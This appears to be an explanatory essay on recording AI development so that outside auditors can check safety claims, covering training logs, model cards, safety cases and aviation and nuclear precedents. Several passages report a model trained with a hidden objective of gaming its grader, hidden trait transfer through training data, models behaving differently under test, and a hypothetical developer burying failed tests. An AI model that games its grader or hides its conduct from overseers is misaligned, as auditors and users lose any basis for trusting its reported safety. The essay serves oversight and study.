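# Documenting AI Development So That It Can Be Audited

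## Why auditors need records of how a model was made

Documenting AI development means recording how a company makes an AI model: what data it used, how it trained and tested the model, which dangers it foresaw and what it decided to do about them. These records are meant to let people outside the company check its claims about the model's safety. Researchers have urged developers to keep them since about 2018, and a few laws now require it. The more ambitious proposals also call for a written risk analysis at each stage of development.

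Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and an auditor can read those lines. A general-purpose AI model, the kind that can draft a contract and debug a program, is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which an automated training process has adjusted repeatedly using a large set of examples. Auditors need records of how the model was made because nobody can reliably tell from these numbers which examples were used, who chose them, or which tests the model failed during development.

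### The stages of development

Most accounts agree on the outline of AI development, although the stages overlap and developers do not follow one fixed sequence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists data as the first stage, while other schemes put planning first.

During planning, the developer decides what the model is for, how large to make it and how much computing power to use. At the end of this stage the developer has a plan and a budget, and any account of the risks is still a forecast.

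Next, staff and contractors collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They delete duplicates and filter out harmful content, sometimes including dangerous technical knowledge. The resulting training dataset does not show what the filters removed.

In pre-training, the first and largest round of training, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this time the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given moment. The final checkpoint is the base model, which contains broad information but does not yet work as a product.

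Post-training makes the base model usable. The developer trains it further on chosen examples, or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and alternates this training with tests until the results meet the developer's specification. This produces a candidate checkpoint, usually the last of many. The process also affects the test results, because a developer that stops when the score is good enough will always have a good final score.

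Testing of the candidate produces a set of results: what the model can do, how often its safeguards fail, and under which conditions.

Staff often use a model for the company's own work before its release, when there may be no public description of it. Outsiders know especially little about systems at this stage, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

To release a model, the developer either adds filters, tools and an interface and offers it to customers, or publishes its parameters for anyone to download. The developer usually also publishes a model card or system card that describes the model, its tests and its limits.

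Developers continue to fine-tune models and change the software around them after release, and each change creates a new version, sometimes under the same name.

Rule-makers have focused mostly on the late stages of a model's lifecycle. An AI risk project at MIT used a language model to sort a collection of governance documents by lifecycle stage. The documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation, rather than data collection. By those later stages, developers have already built the dataset and made most of the decisions about training.

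### What tests of the finished model leave out

Why not simply test the released model very thoroughly? It is the released model that can hurt people, after all.

Suppose a company tests three checkpoints of a new model in March to see whether it will help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. Two of them give usable help. The team decides that the test questions were badly written, rewrites them, runs them on the third checkpoint and finds no usable help. The company reports that result in the system card. In April, other engineers fine-tune the model for another week because it refuses too many ordinary medical questions. The company releases the April version under the name the model had in March.

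An auditor who tests the released model in June can measure how often it refuses, and with enough effort she may find questions it should refuse but doesn't. But she can't learn from these tests that two runs in March came out badly, or that the published result came from a different checkpoint than the one on sale. There may be an innocent explanation, such as bad questions, but to judge that she needs the original questions and answers, a dated note of the decision to discard them, and a record of which checkpoint each test used.

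*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, observes that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation schemes and 22 empirical studies of their use. It points out that nobody can deduce the development process from the finished components, and that a company that kept no records at the time may find it very hard to reconstruct that process.

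The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. It adds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well because it has picked up signs of a test, more tests of the same sort will not help much.

An experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how much auditors' access can matter. A red team trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of getting high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader was biased. Four other teams then looked for the fault without knowing how the red team had trained the model. Three of them had the model's parameters and a sample of its training data, and they found the objective through a small set of training documents that described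 the grader's biases. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed to diagnose the objective, as United Nations University notes in its summary of the experiment.

This evidence comes from one game with one planted fault, and only one team worked without access to the model's parameters and training data. The successful teams had both, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The red team also provided an honest sample, which an auditor can't count on from a reluctant company. Still, the decisive clue was in the training data, and the team that could see only the finished model's answers missed it.

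Sometimes an auditor needs more than the dataset a model was trained on. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a marked preference for owls or a broad tendency to misbehave, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. An auditor could read every line of such a dataset and see only numbers, so she would also need its provenance, the record of which model produced it.

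How broadly this effect applies is unsettled. Nature Asia, summarising the study, notes that the traits were mostly simple ones and that the mechanism is unclear. A later paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the danger is narrower, and the auditor also needs a record of which fine-tuning method the developer used.

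### Documentation, safety analysis, evaluation, verification, audit

People use these words loosely, and a law that asks for one of them may deliver very little of the others.

Documentation is whatever the developer writes down or logs, which is different from transparency. Winecoff and Bogen point out that a company may document a system completely without showing the documentation to anyone, and that what it does publish may not reflect the most relevant parts. In the pathogen example, the system card was public, but the two bad runs were, at best, recorded in an internal file.

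A safety analysis is an argument about what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and what the developer is doing about it. It draws on test results but also has to cover failures that nobody has seen yet. A company can keep perfect training logs without having done a safety analysis.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" for confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An auditor who measures a model's refusals in June has evaluated the model but has not verified the company's claim to have tested that version before release.

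Under a software standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, an audit is an independent check of whether a piece of software, and the way people made it, meet criteria such as regulations and plans. The auditor must therefore be independent, have criteria to judge against, and examine the process as well as the product. Audits differ in how much confidence they deserve, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to reflect this. Audits also go out of date, and if a developer keeps changing a model, a conclusion about it may mislead within days or weeks.

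### Where the idea came from

The first widely used templates were not meant for auditors. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, March 2018) aimed to make dataset creators reflect and to help users choose datasets. It borrowed from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. The template is a list of questions for creators about why the dataset exists, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and what nobody should use it for. Creators were to read all the questions before collecting anything and answer each group at the relevant stage, so the record would grow with the work. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

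Later that year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a companion document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is one or two pages long, with nine sections and test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and the cards were meant to reveal such differences before a model was used. The template requires less information about how the model was made. It notes that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide", and it does not require a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. Model cards still became widely used, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses about 32,000 of them.

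In January 2020, Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, linked documentation to auditing in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They argued that outside auditors arrive too late, after a system has done harm, and see only its outputs. They proposed that a company's own staff audit the system during development, in five steps: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Much of their method came from older industries. They took "failure modes and effects analysis" from safety engineering, where a team lists the foreseeable ways a design can fail and ranks them by likelihood and severity. They also borrowed the design history file, which United States law requires makers of medical devices to keep. It must include evidence from each stage of development and a hazard analysis that the makers update as new risks appear.

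The audit procedure described by Raji and colleagues also shows that software practice fell far short of keeping such records. Documents are sometimes missing, in which case the auditor may have the product team write them afterwards or write them herself. These documents are better than nothing, but they are weaker evidence than documents written before anybody knew there would be an audit.

Three months later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) shifted the emphasis from description to evidence, focusing on verifiable claims, which are statements that evidence could show to be false. It said that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps in their design and development. It recommended that standards bodies draw up requirements for audit trails, similar to the flight recorders on airliners, for safety-critical applications of AI only. These trails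 could run from the first definition of the problem to the analysis of an accident. The paper also recommended a task force on how to organise and fund third-party audits.

In *AI System Documentation* (2024), NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, treats documentation as a critical input to evaluation and agrees that developers should keep it for some years after a system goes out of use. Among the parties it consulted, a law firm suggested three years and a group of music associations suggested at least seven.

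### The case in five premises

The argument for making developers keep records throughout a model's lifecycle, and analyse the risks as they go, depends on all five premises below. Each can fail separately, and some failures are more serious than others. An incomplete record is still useful to an auditor, but one that nobody can check may be worse than none, because the company appears to have been examined when it has only described itself.

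1. Rule-makers can specify in advance which facts matter for safety, and developers can record them. Auditors do have lists, but the lists differ. In evidence to NTIA, the accounting firm PwC asked for material on governance, controls, training data and every round of testing. A company called Audit AI set the minimum at whatever one would need to train the model again, down to the random seed. With the second list one could rebuild the model in the pathogen example and never learn that anybody had thrown out two test runs. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues admitted that they were uncertain which claims it was most important to verify.

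2. Developers will record these facts fully, at a bearable cost. Gebru and colleagues expected datasheets to take time and to expose companies to legal risk. When they tried their questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical ones if these stood together under one heading.

3. Somebody other than the developer can show that the records are true and complete. Completeness is the harder half. An auditor can compare a logged test with the checkpoint it names, but a test that nobody logged leaves her nothing to compare.

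4. Auditors can get at the records and understand them. Companies have legitimate secrets, and access today usually depends on individually negotiated contracts. Under these, Brundage and colleagues write, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the work. An auditor with full access still needs to know what she is looking at.

5. Audit findings change what developers do. There is some encouragement here: Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems which developers then addressed before release. Those were tests of models, though, and the developers had agreed to them. What a company does when an auditor it did not invite finds something expensive in its files is another matter, and Raji and colleagues already feared that audits could turn into "acts of reputation management".

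## What a training record contains, stage by stage

The first premise is that rule-makers can list the important facts in advance and that developers can write them down. Two recent proposals are attempts at such a list for all of development. One is for a log that software adds a line to whenever something happens. The other is for a collection of documents and data, each with a check for an auditor to run.

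*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of model development and deployment. Small pieces of code in the developer's training and serving software write an entry when a training run starts, the software saves a checkpoint, a test ends or a new version goes live. Every entry records the time, who or what acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. An auditor can filter the log by a model's identifier to see that model's history in order. People add approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control) and attestations (statements that, for example, the data licences are in order) by hand, and each of these entries includes its owner's name.

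*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the auditor needs. Its table lists the evidence for each phase of development and pairs each piece with a check. Some of this evidence never passes through training software, such as the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee, which an auditor would use to find out whether the company deployed a model while safety concerns were unresolved. The log records the reason for an approval but has no field for who objected.

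Both lists are easier to judge next to a real record. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, publishes nearly all of its records for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of the entire "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency. A few other developers release much the same material, such as that described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) for a model trained on AMD's chips. Ai2 wants other people to copy its work, and its largest Olmo 3 model has only 32 billion parameters. Its release is therefore close to the most that any developer will publish, and a commercial company would publish much less.

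### Plans, data and computing power

The planning record contains the model's purpose, its budget, the risks the developer foresees and the approval to start training, which Ojewale and colleagues would log. Gomez and colleagues also ask for written limits on risk, such as zero tolerance for help with biological or chemical weapons. An auditor can compare these limits with what the company later deployed.

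Plans are useful evidence only if they are dated. For *LoopTitan* (2026), a paper on model design, AI agents ran the experiments, but researchers wrote or approved a specification for each of the 12 studies. Each specification named the models to compare, the settings that could vary, the result that would count as an answer and the budget in chip-hours. For 11 of the studies, the researchers also registered predictions before they had results. An auditor can use these records to check whether anyone changed the success criteria after seeing the results. The company in the pathogen example had no earlier document that defined a bad question.

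The plan should also state what the developer is starting from, because many models are built on another developer's model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count Ai2's own search agent, DR Tulu, as fully open. Ai2 published the agent's training pipeline, but the pre-training data for its base model are not fully available. An auditor could therefore trace the agent back to the base model, but not to all of its pre-training data. When a developer uses someone else's base model, Ojewale and colleagues ask for the exact version, where the developer got it, the licence, and the model card the developer relied on.

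The two proposals mostly agree on data. The developer records where each source came from, how it collected the material, what the licence allows, how it removed duplicates and harmful content, and which version of the dataset was final. Gomez and colleagues add a log of what the filters removed, including the rules applied and the volumes removed. They would also have the auditor confirm that the filters caught known kinds of harmful content. A developer that claims to have removed dangerous virology papers needs such a log to show that it did.

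Ai2 released both the mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that it used for pre-training and the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it drew the mix. Anyone can compare the two to see what the selection left out. But Ai2 had already cleaned the pool, so anyone who wants to see what the cleaning removed would have to rerun Ai2's published code on the original material.

The pre-training record is mostly settings and measurements. The settings include the model's design, the code version, the order of the data and the learning rate. The measurements include the model's error at each step, the number of chips in use, and any crashes and restarts. An auditor needs both to determine whether the run produced the model's parameters and how much computing power it used. Several US laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer may have a reason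 to report a lower figure.

The Olmo 3 figures show how she could check such a number in two ways. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a hundredth of the legal threshold. Ettinger and colleagues also report that training used 512 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 chips for 35 days, or roughly 980,000 chip-hours. At its theoretical peak, a chip of this type performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster could have performed about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The two figures are consistent if the chips ran at about 30% of their peak, which is unremarkable for a long run with crashes. If a developer reported the same model and data but ten times the chip-hours, the auditor would want to know what the extra chip-hours were used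 for.

Ettinger and colleagues caution that the 56 days they report, from the start of training to the final tests, cover only the application of their best recipe and exclude any longer research that might have gone into finding it. A record of the final run alone would also omit that research.

### Checkpoints, rewards and tests

A saved checkpoint is only useful to an auditor if she knows what came before and after it. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents train models, and it has a compact format for this. Each experiment becomes one record:

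$$z = (\theta^{\text{in}}, a, \theta^{\text{out}}, e)$$

Here θ^in is the checkpoint the experiment started from, *a* is what the agent did to it, including the data and settings it used, θ^out is the checkpoint that resulted, and *e* is the evidence from tests. The output of one experiment is the input of the next, so anyone with the records can trace a model back to all its ancestors. The store is append-only, meaning that agents can add records but not change old ones.

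Names are a poor substitute for such links, because a developer can give a new file an old name. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a post-training study that uses Ai2's models, lists Olmo 3 7B as a chain of four checkpoints, from the base model to the final one. It pins each download to a fingerprint, a short code computed from the files that changes if they do. A developer can also record the order of the training data. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 saved training states and code that regenerates the data used at any step, so an outsider can resume training from a saved point and know which data the model was trained on next.

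Post-training needs a different kind of record. To post-train Olmo 3, Ai2 fine-tuned the base model on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and then used reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's own attempts. For the first two steps, the record consists of the examples, the pairs and their sources. For reinforcement learning, it consists of the prompts, the model's answers and the scoring method. Where people supplied the judgments, Ojewale and colleagues would also keep any "reward model", a second model that learns from those judgments and then scores the answers. An auditor needs to find out which behaviour the developer rewarded, intentionally or not.

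Ai2 ran each of these steps several times with different settings and chose among the results. Any large developer does this, so the history of the chosen model leaves out most of the work. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) shows a simple way to record that work when AI agents run the experiments. Its public log has one line for every trial an agent submitted, with the idea behind it, the earlier trial it built on, its status and its score. An auditor could use such a log to count the attempts before the successful one.

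A test record needs the checkpoint, the exact questions, the settings, the marking method, the raw answers and the date. Gomez and colleagues want the unredacted reports of red teams (people who attack the model to find its weaknesses), with every attack and response. The auditor then checks whether the developer fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the prompts that had worked. For tests of dangerous abilities, she also checks whether the testers tried seriously to draw the ability out, which is harder because a score of zero looks the same in a log whether the test was careless or thorough.

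The automatic log is clearly better at capturing bad results because the software writes its entry when the test ends, before anyone has judged the score. In the pathogen example, the two failed runs would be in the log with their dates, as long as the team ran them through software connected to it.

### Release and later changes

Ojewale and colleagues want an entry at release that records who authorised it, for what use, based on which tests, and with what conditions or waivers. They suggest that regulators of particular industries could add rules, such as requiring every deployment entry to have an earlier approval that covers it. A program can check a rule like that in seconds, but it can't check whether the person who approved the release had read the test results.

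The release record also has to describe more than the model. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a system's configuration as six things:

$$c = (k, d, f, \theta, p, e)$$

What users see from an AI system depends on its code, the data, the rules for transforming the data, the model's parameters, the prompts and the computing environment. To reproduce something the system did last March, the developer must have kept the March version of all six. For example, if a company rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, the model may refuse more or fewer requests even though its parameters haven't changed.

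After release, the record grows with each update, complaint and incident. Developers often handle this badly by editing a document in place. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers templates for documenting data, models and applications, and recommends treating each completed version as unchangeable. Otherwise, the version of a model card that a customer read in May may no longer exist in August. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding of a similar loss, in which the company's routine deletion schedule erased the conversations around an incident before investigators could read them.

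The two proposals therefore agree on most of the technical facts but differ on how to record what people decide and do. Gomez and colleagues rely on minutes, interviews and incident files because they think an auditor without them can confirm that a safety control exists but not that anyone follows it. Ojewale and colleagues want decisions in the same structured log as everything else, where they are easy to search and hard to alter unnoticed. Their working code covers only fine-tuning and serving models to users; they describe the pre-training part but have not implemented it.

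Ai2's release doesn't settle this disagreement. Its list for Olmo 3 includes data, code, checkpoints, testing tools and training logs, but no approvals, waivers or minutes. An outsider with enough chips could nearly reproduce the model but still wouldn't know who approved its release or whether anyone objected.

### Tracing one refusal rate

Suppose a company claims in a system card that its model, Heron, refuses 96.8% of harmful requests. An auditor wants to know whether that is true of the version customers are using. She starts from the files on the company's servers and works backwards through four records.

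| Record | What it contains | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Release REL-19, 2 May | Parameters with fingerprint b71e; system prompt SP-6; approval by the head of safety, who cites test EV-88 | Files on the servers have fingerprint b71e |
| Test EV-88, 14 April | Checkpoint CK-412 with fingerprint b71e; system prompt SP-6; question set HQ-5; 1,000 answers, 968 of them refusals | Fingerprint and prompt match the release; her own count of the refusals agrees |
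| Checkpoint CK-412, 11 April | Output of training run PT-31, which began from checkpoint CK-377 and used dataset PD-12 | The log of PT-31 ends with this checkpoint |
| Dataset PD-12, 3 April | 260,000 pairs of answers, with their sources and filters | No question from HQ-5 is in the data |

The last check is needed because a model trained on the test questions may refuse those and little else. If all four checks pass, the claim stands, with two limits. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the figure by about one percentage point either way, and HQ-5 may be a poor sample of what malicious people ask. The auditor could also trace CK-377 back to the base model and its pre-training data, but she probably doesn't need to for a refusal rate. To check a claim that the model never learned some piece of dangerous biology, she would have to go all the way back to the filters.

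Suppose that on 20 April an engineer fine-tunes CK-412 for a day on 8,000 medical questions, because it has been refusing too many questions of that kind. The log has no entry for this run. The company releases the new version on 2 May, and whoever fills in REL-19 copies the fingerprint from the test report.

The auditor finds the problem at the first step. The files on the servers have the fingerprint e05a, which matches no checkpoint in the log. She knows that the company is selling a model it didn't test, but not what anyone did to that model, or why. She can run HQ-5 on the released version herself. If she gets 91%, that replaces one number in the system card. Every other result in the card also came from CK-412, and without the 8,000 examples she has no good way to tell which tests to repeat.

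It would be worse if the company had recorded only names, without fingerprints. The test report and the release record would both read "Heron final", all the documents would match, and she would confirm a refusal rate that was measured on a different model.

An automatic log makes this accident less likely but doesn't rule it out. To use the library from Ojewale and colleagues, an engineer adds a few lines of code that connect a training script to the log. Without those lines, the script still trains the model just as well, but the log has no entry for the run.

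### Facts that nobody thought to ask for

The trace works because the auditor knew what to look for. A more serious objection to the first premise is that nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter. Before the experiment with owls and number sequences, few people would have thought to record which model had written a list of numbers. A form fixed by law today, such as the European Union's Model Documentation Form, can only cover risks that somebody has already imagined.

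One reply is that developers don't need to know, because they can keep the raw material and search it when a question comes up. OpenAI did this after its models began to mention goblins often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, because a reward signal in its training happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company searched the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and then raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data.

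No regulator would have thought to include goblins on a reporting form. OpenAI could find the cause of the fault because it still had the data and knew what it had rewarded. This was the company's own investigation of a harmless fault, so it doesn't show that an outsider investigating a harmful one would get the same access.

Outsiders have done something similar with Ai2's models, where everything was already public. *Predictive data debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, reports that training on Ai2's pairs of better and worse answers improved a model's general performance but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the "better" answer went along with a harmful request. By Ai2's account, the same method also found a behaviour that nobody would have tested for, without anyone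 having to define it first. The model had become more inclined to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

With saved checkpoints, researchers can also investigate questions raised later, even if the developer didn't foresee them. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* ran text about harmful subjects through 39 checkpoints from across the training of Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, closely spaced at the start and further apart later.

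The reply is good, but it has limits. A search for "goblin" works because the word appears in the text, but a search for "owl" would find nothing in the number sequences, which never contained the word. Refusals may also be a favourable case, since a habit that comes from the broad shift towards acting as an assistant may not be traceable to a short list of examples. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a log records the order of events and not their causes, so someone still has to run experiments to show that the suspect data were responsible.

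Some facts also disappear unless somebody writes them down at the time. Raw data won't contain the reason a team discarded a test or the objection a manager overruled, and nobody can reliably work out afterwards which of forty similar files was the parent of the released model. This suggests a weaker version of the first premise that is easier to defend. Rule-makers have to require four things, without having to predict every fact that will matter: the links between versions, a line for every test and trial including the failures, the decisions with their reasons, and the retention of the raw material long enough for somebody to go back to it.

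### How much a developer can keep

To judge whether this amount of material is practical, we can consider a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, the interval in *SwaFlow*, there will be 1,000 checkpoints. The sizes below are rough estimates.

| Material | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Event log, settings, approvals and test scores | A few gigabytes |
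| 100 million answers from reinforcement learning, with scores | 2 terabytes |
| Pre-training text | 80 terabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints, parameters only | 2,000 terabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints with everything needed to resume training | 14,000 terabytes |

The records that an auditor would use most take up almost no space. Even the full training text would fit on a few large hard drives. Checkpoints take up nearly all of the storage. Keeping the complete set would cost about $280,000 a month at a typical cloud storage price of around $20 per terabyte per month. That is little compared with the cost of training such a model, but developers are unlikely to want to pay it for ten years and for every experiment. Keeping the parameters of 50 well-chosen checkpoints would take 100 terabytes and cost about $2,000 a month.

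Open developers already make choices of this kind. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, announces 1,707 intermediate checkpoints for five models, but the largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters. The *SwaFlow* team saved more training states than it published. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* comes with a one-line record of each trial, but not the raw output of the machines that ran the trials.

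Ojewale and colleagues expect continuous use and monitoring to generate millions of records, which is surely too low for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Users' conversations are also full of private information, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the main log hold fingerprints and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter control. This protects users, but an auditor who asks a question late may need a conversation that the developer has since deleted.

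For most of the record, the harder problem is reading it. No auditor will read 100 million scored answers, so she'll need software to search and summarise them and flag what looks odd. Gomez and colleagues point out in their discussion of automated auditing that somebody then has to check the software as well.

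## Safety analysis before training, before use and after changes

An auditor can learn from the training record what a developer did, but she also needs to know what the developer thought could go wrong. No software records that automatically, so somebody has to write a safety analysis. Under the first premise, rule-makers must also be able to say what belongs in this analysis, and developers must be able to write it early enough for it to change anything.

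### The parts of a safety analysis

Safety engineers give most of their key terms fixed meanings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definitions from an international guide for standards writers. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The analyst lists the hazards and estimates the risk from each. She removes the hazards she can, adds safeguards against the others and cites evidence that the safeguards work. Some risk always remains, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or reduce it further.

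Their example for AI is a model that can help with chemical or biological weapons because its pre-training data included the relevant science. The data are too vast for the developer to remove all of that science, so the developer trains the model on human judgments to refuse such requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds a method that makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers. Models trained on human approval also tend to flatter their users, and the risk owner may have to accept this side effect.

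A test report is only one input to a safety analysis. Heron, the invented model whose refusal rate the auditor traced, refused 968 of 1,000 harmful requests in its test. If customers send 5,000 such requests a month, it will answer about 160. The analyst has to ask how many of those answers would help someone do harm, whether a refused user could get an answer by rephrasing the request, and whether anyone at the company would notice. If the released version refuses only 91%, the number of answers rises to 450, and she has to decide whether the other safeguards are still adequate.

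A safety case goes further by giving an argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. ONR's *Safety cases*, the current guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, asks for a visible trail from claims through arguments to evidence. One claim might be that the fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The evidence might be calculations and experiments, and the argument explains why those results apply to this fuel in this reactor. Safety cases for AI sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The reader has to guess why a model that does badly on those tests couldn't do something the tests don't cover.

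Very large harms are hard to assess in any of these documents. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there is even a negligible chance that a model will cause an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite and no ordinary estimate of risk makes sense. They turn to a principle from British safety law, under which an operator must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This only partly solves the problem, because hardly any cost is out of proportion to an unlimited harm, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

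### Nuclear plants and medical devices

Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the standard licence requires an adequate safety case for the site's operations. In practice, the operator writes a series of safety cases, each building on the one before.

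During early design, a preliminary report names the main hazards and sets out the criteria the plant must meet. ONR describes a case at this point as "more a statement of future intent, claims, and principles". The pre-construction report has to do much more because construction starts after it. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the predecessor of the current guide, calls for enough analysis by then to prove that the plant can run safely. The operator normally freezes the design at this point and puts later changes through formal change control.

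The pre-operational report covers the plant as built. Operators may commission the plant in two steps, running the equipment without nuclear material before bringing any in. Operators then have to update the operating case to reflect modifications, equipment failures and new knowledge, and ONR expects a full review at least every ten years. Further cases cover shutdown and dismantling.

Under ONR's guidance, the operator should have an adequate safety case for each stage before starting it, and should show how it will control a hazard before the risk arises. If an issue is still open, the operator must justify going ahead and have a plan for resolving it. ONR can also set hold points, where the project waits for its agreement. It doesn't prescribe the format of the documents or the exact list of stages. This gives some support to the first premise, since a regulator can apparently specify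 what an analysis must establish without prescribing a form for every reactor.

Even so, the British system has had trouble with paperwork. A taskforce commissioned by the prime minister called for a "fundamental reset", and in June 2026 ONR replaced two guides with one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as a return to practical documents that operators use, rather than ones "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". In the new guide, ONR also expects operators to disclose where they used AI to draft a safety case or carry out the analysis. AI developers would have at least as much reason to disclose this, since their own models could write a fluent safety case in minutes.

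In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of the text of its rules for medical devices with the international standard ISO 13485. The design history file that Raji and colleagues borrowed for AI is now a "design and development file". It holds or points to the records of how the manufacturer planned, reviewed, tested and changed the design. Before making a change, the manufacturer must assess how it would affect the device's function, safety and intended use, and must consider devices already delivered. FDA inspectors may now also read a company's internal audit reports, which the old rules generally kept from them.

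For devices that contain AI, the FDA also accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to the software, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

### A change that the analysis missed

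The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with MCAS, a software function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle between the wing and the airflow was steep and the g-force was high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

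Boeing's analysts rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Indonesia's transport safety committee pointed out in its 2019 report on the first of the two crashes that the "major" rating meant Boeing didn't have to do the more rigorous analysis that traces how individual faults could combine.

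In March 2016, after flight tests revealed poor handling at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. MCAS could now move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty sensor was enough to trigger the function. MCAS could activate again seconds after a pilot had corrected it. Its rating remained "major" after these changes.

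The official inquiries found several places where the analysis had come apart from the aircraft:

- The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In a real failure the same fault also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crew has much more to make sense of.
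- The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said that they didn't.
- An international team of aviation authorities concluded that the documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as one complete function.
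- A committee of the House of Representatives found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was about four seconds. Boeing did not pass this on to the FAA.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

Boeing had plenty of documents, and the rating may have been defensible for the function it originally described. But nobody checked which of its assumptions had depended on the 0.6 degrees and the second trigger. AI developers make such changes routinely. A company might approve a model for answering questions and later let it run code on customers' computers, with the same parameters and test results. The old refusal tests would still be accurate, but they would cover only a small part of what could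 now go wrong.

### The Nimrod's safety case

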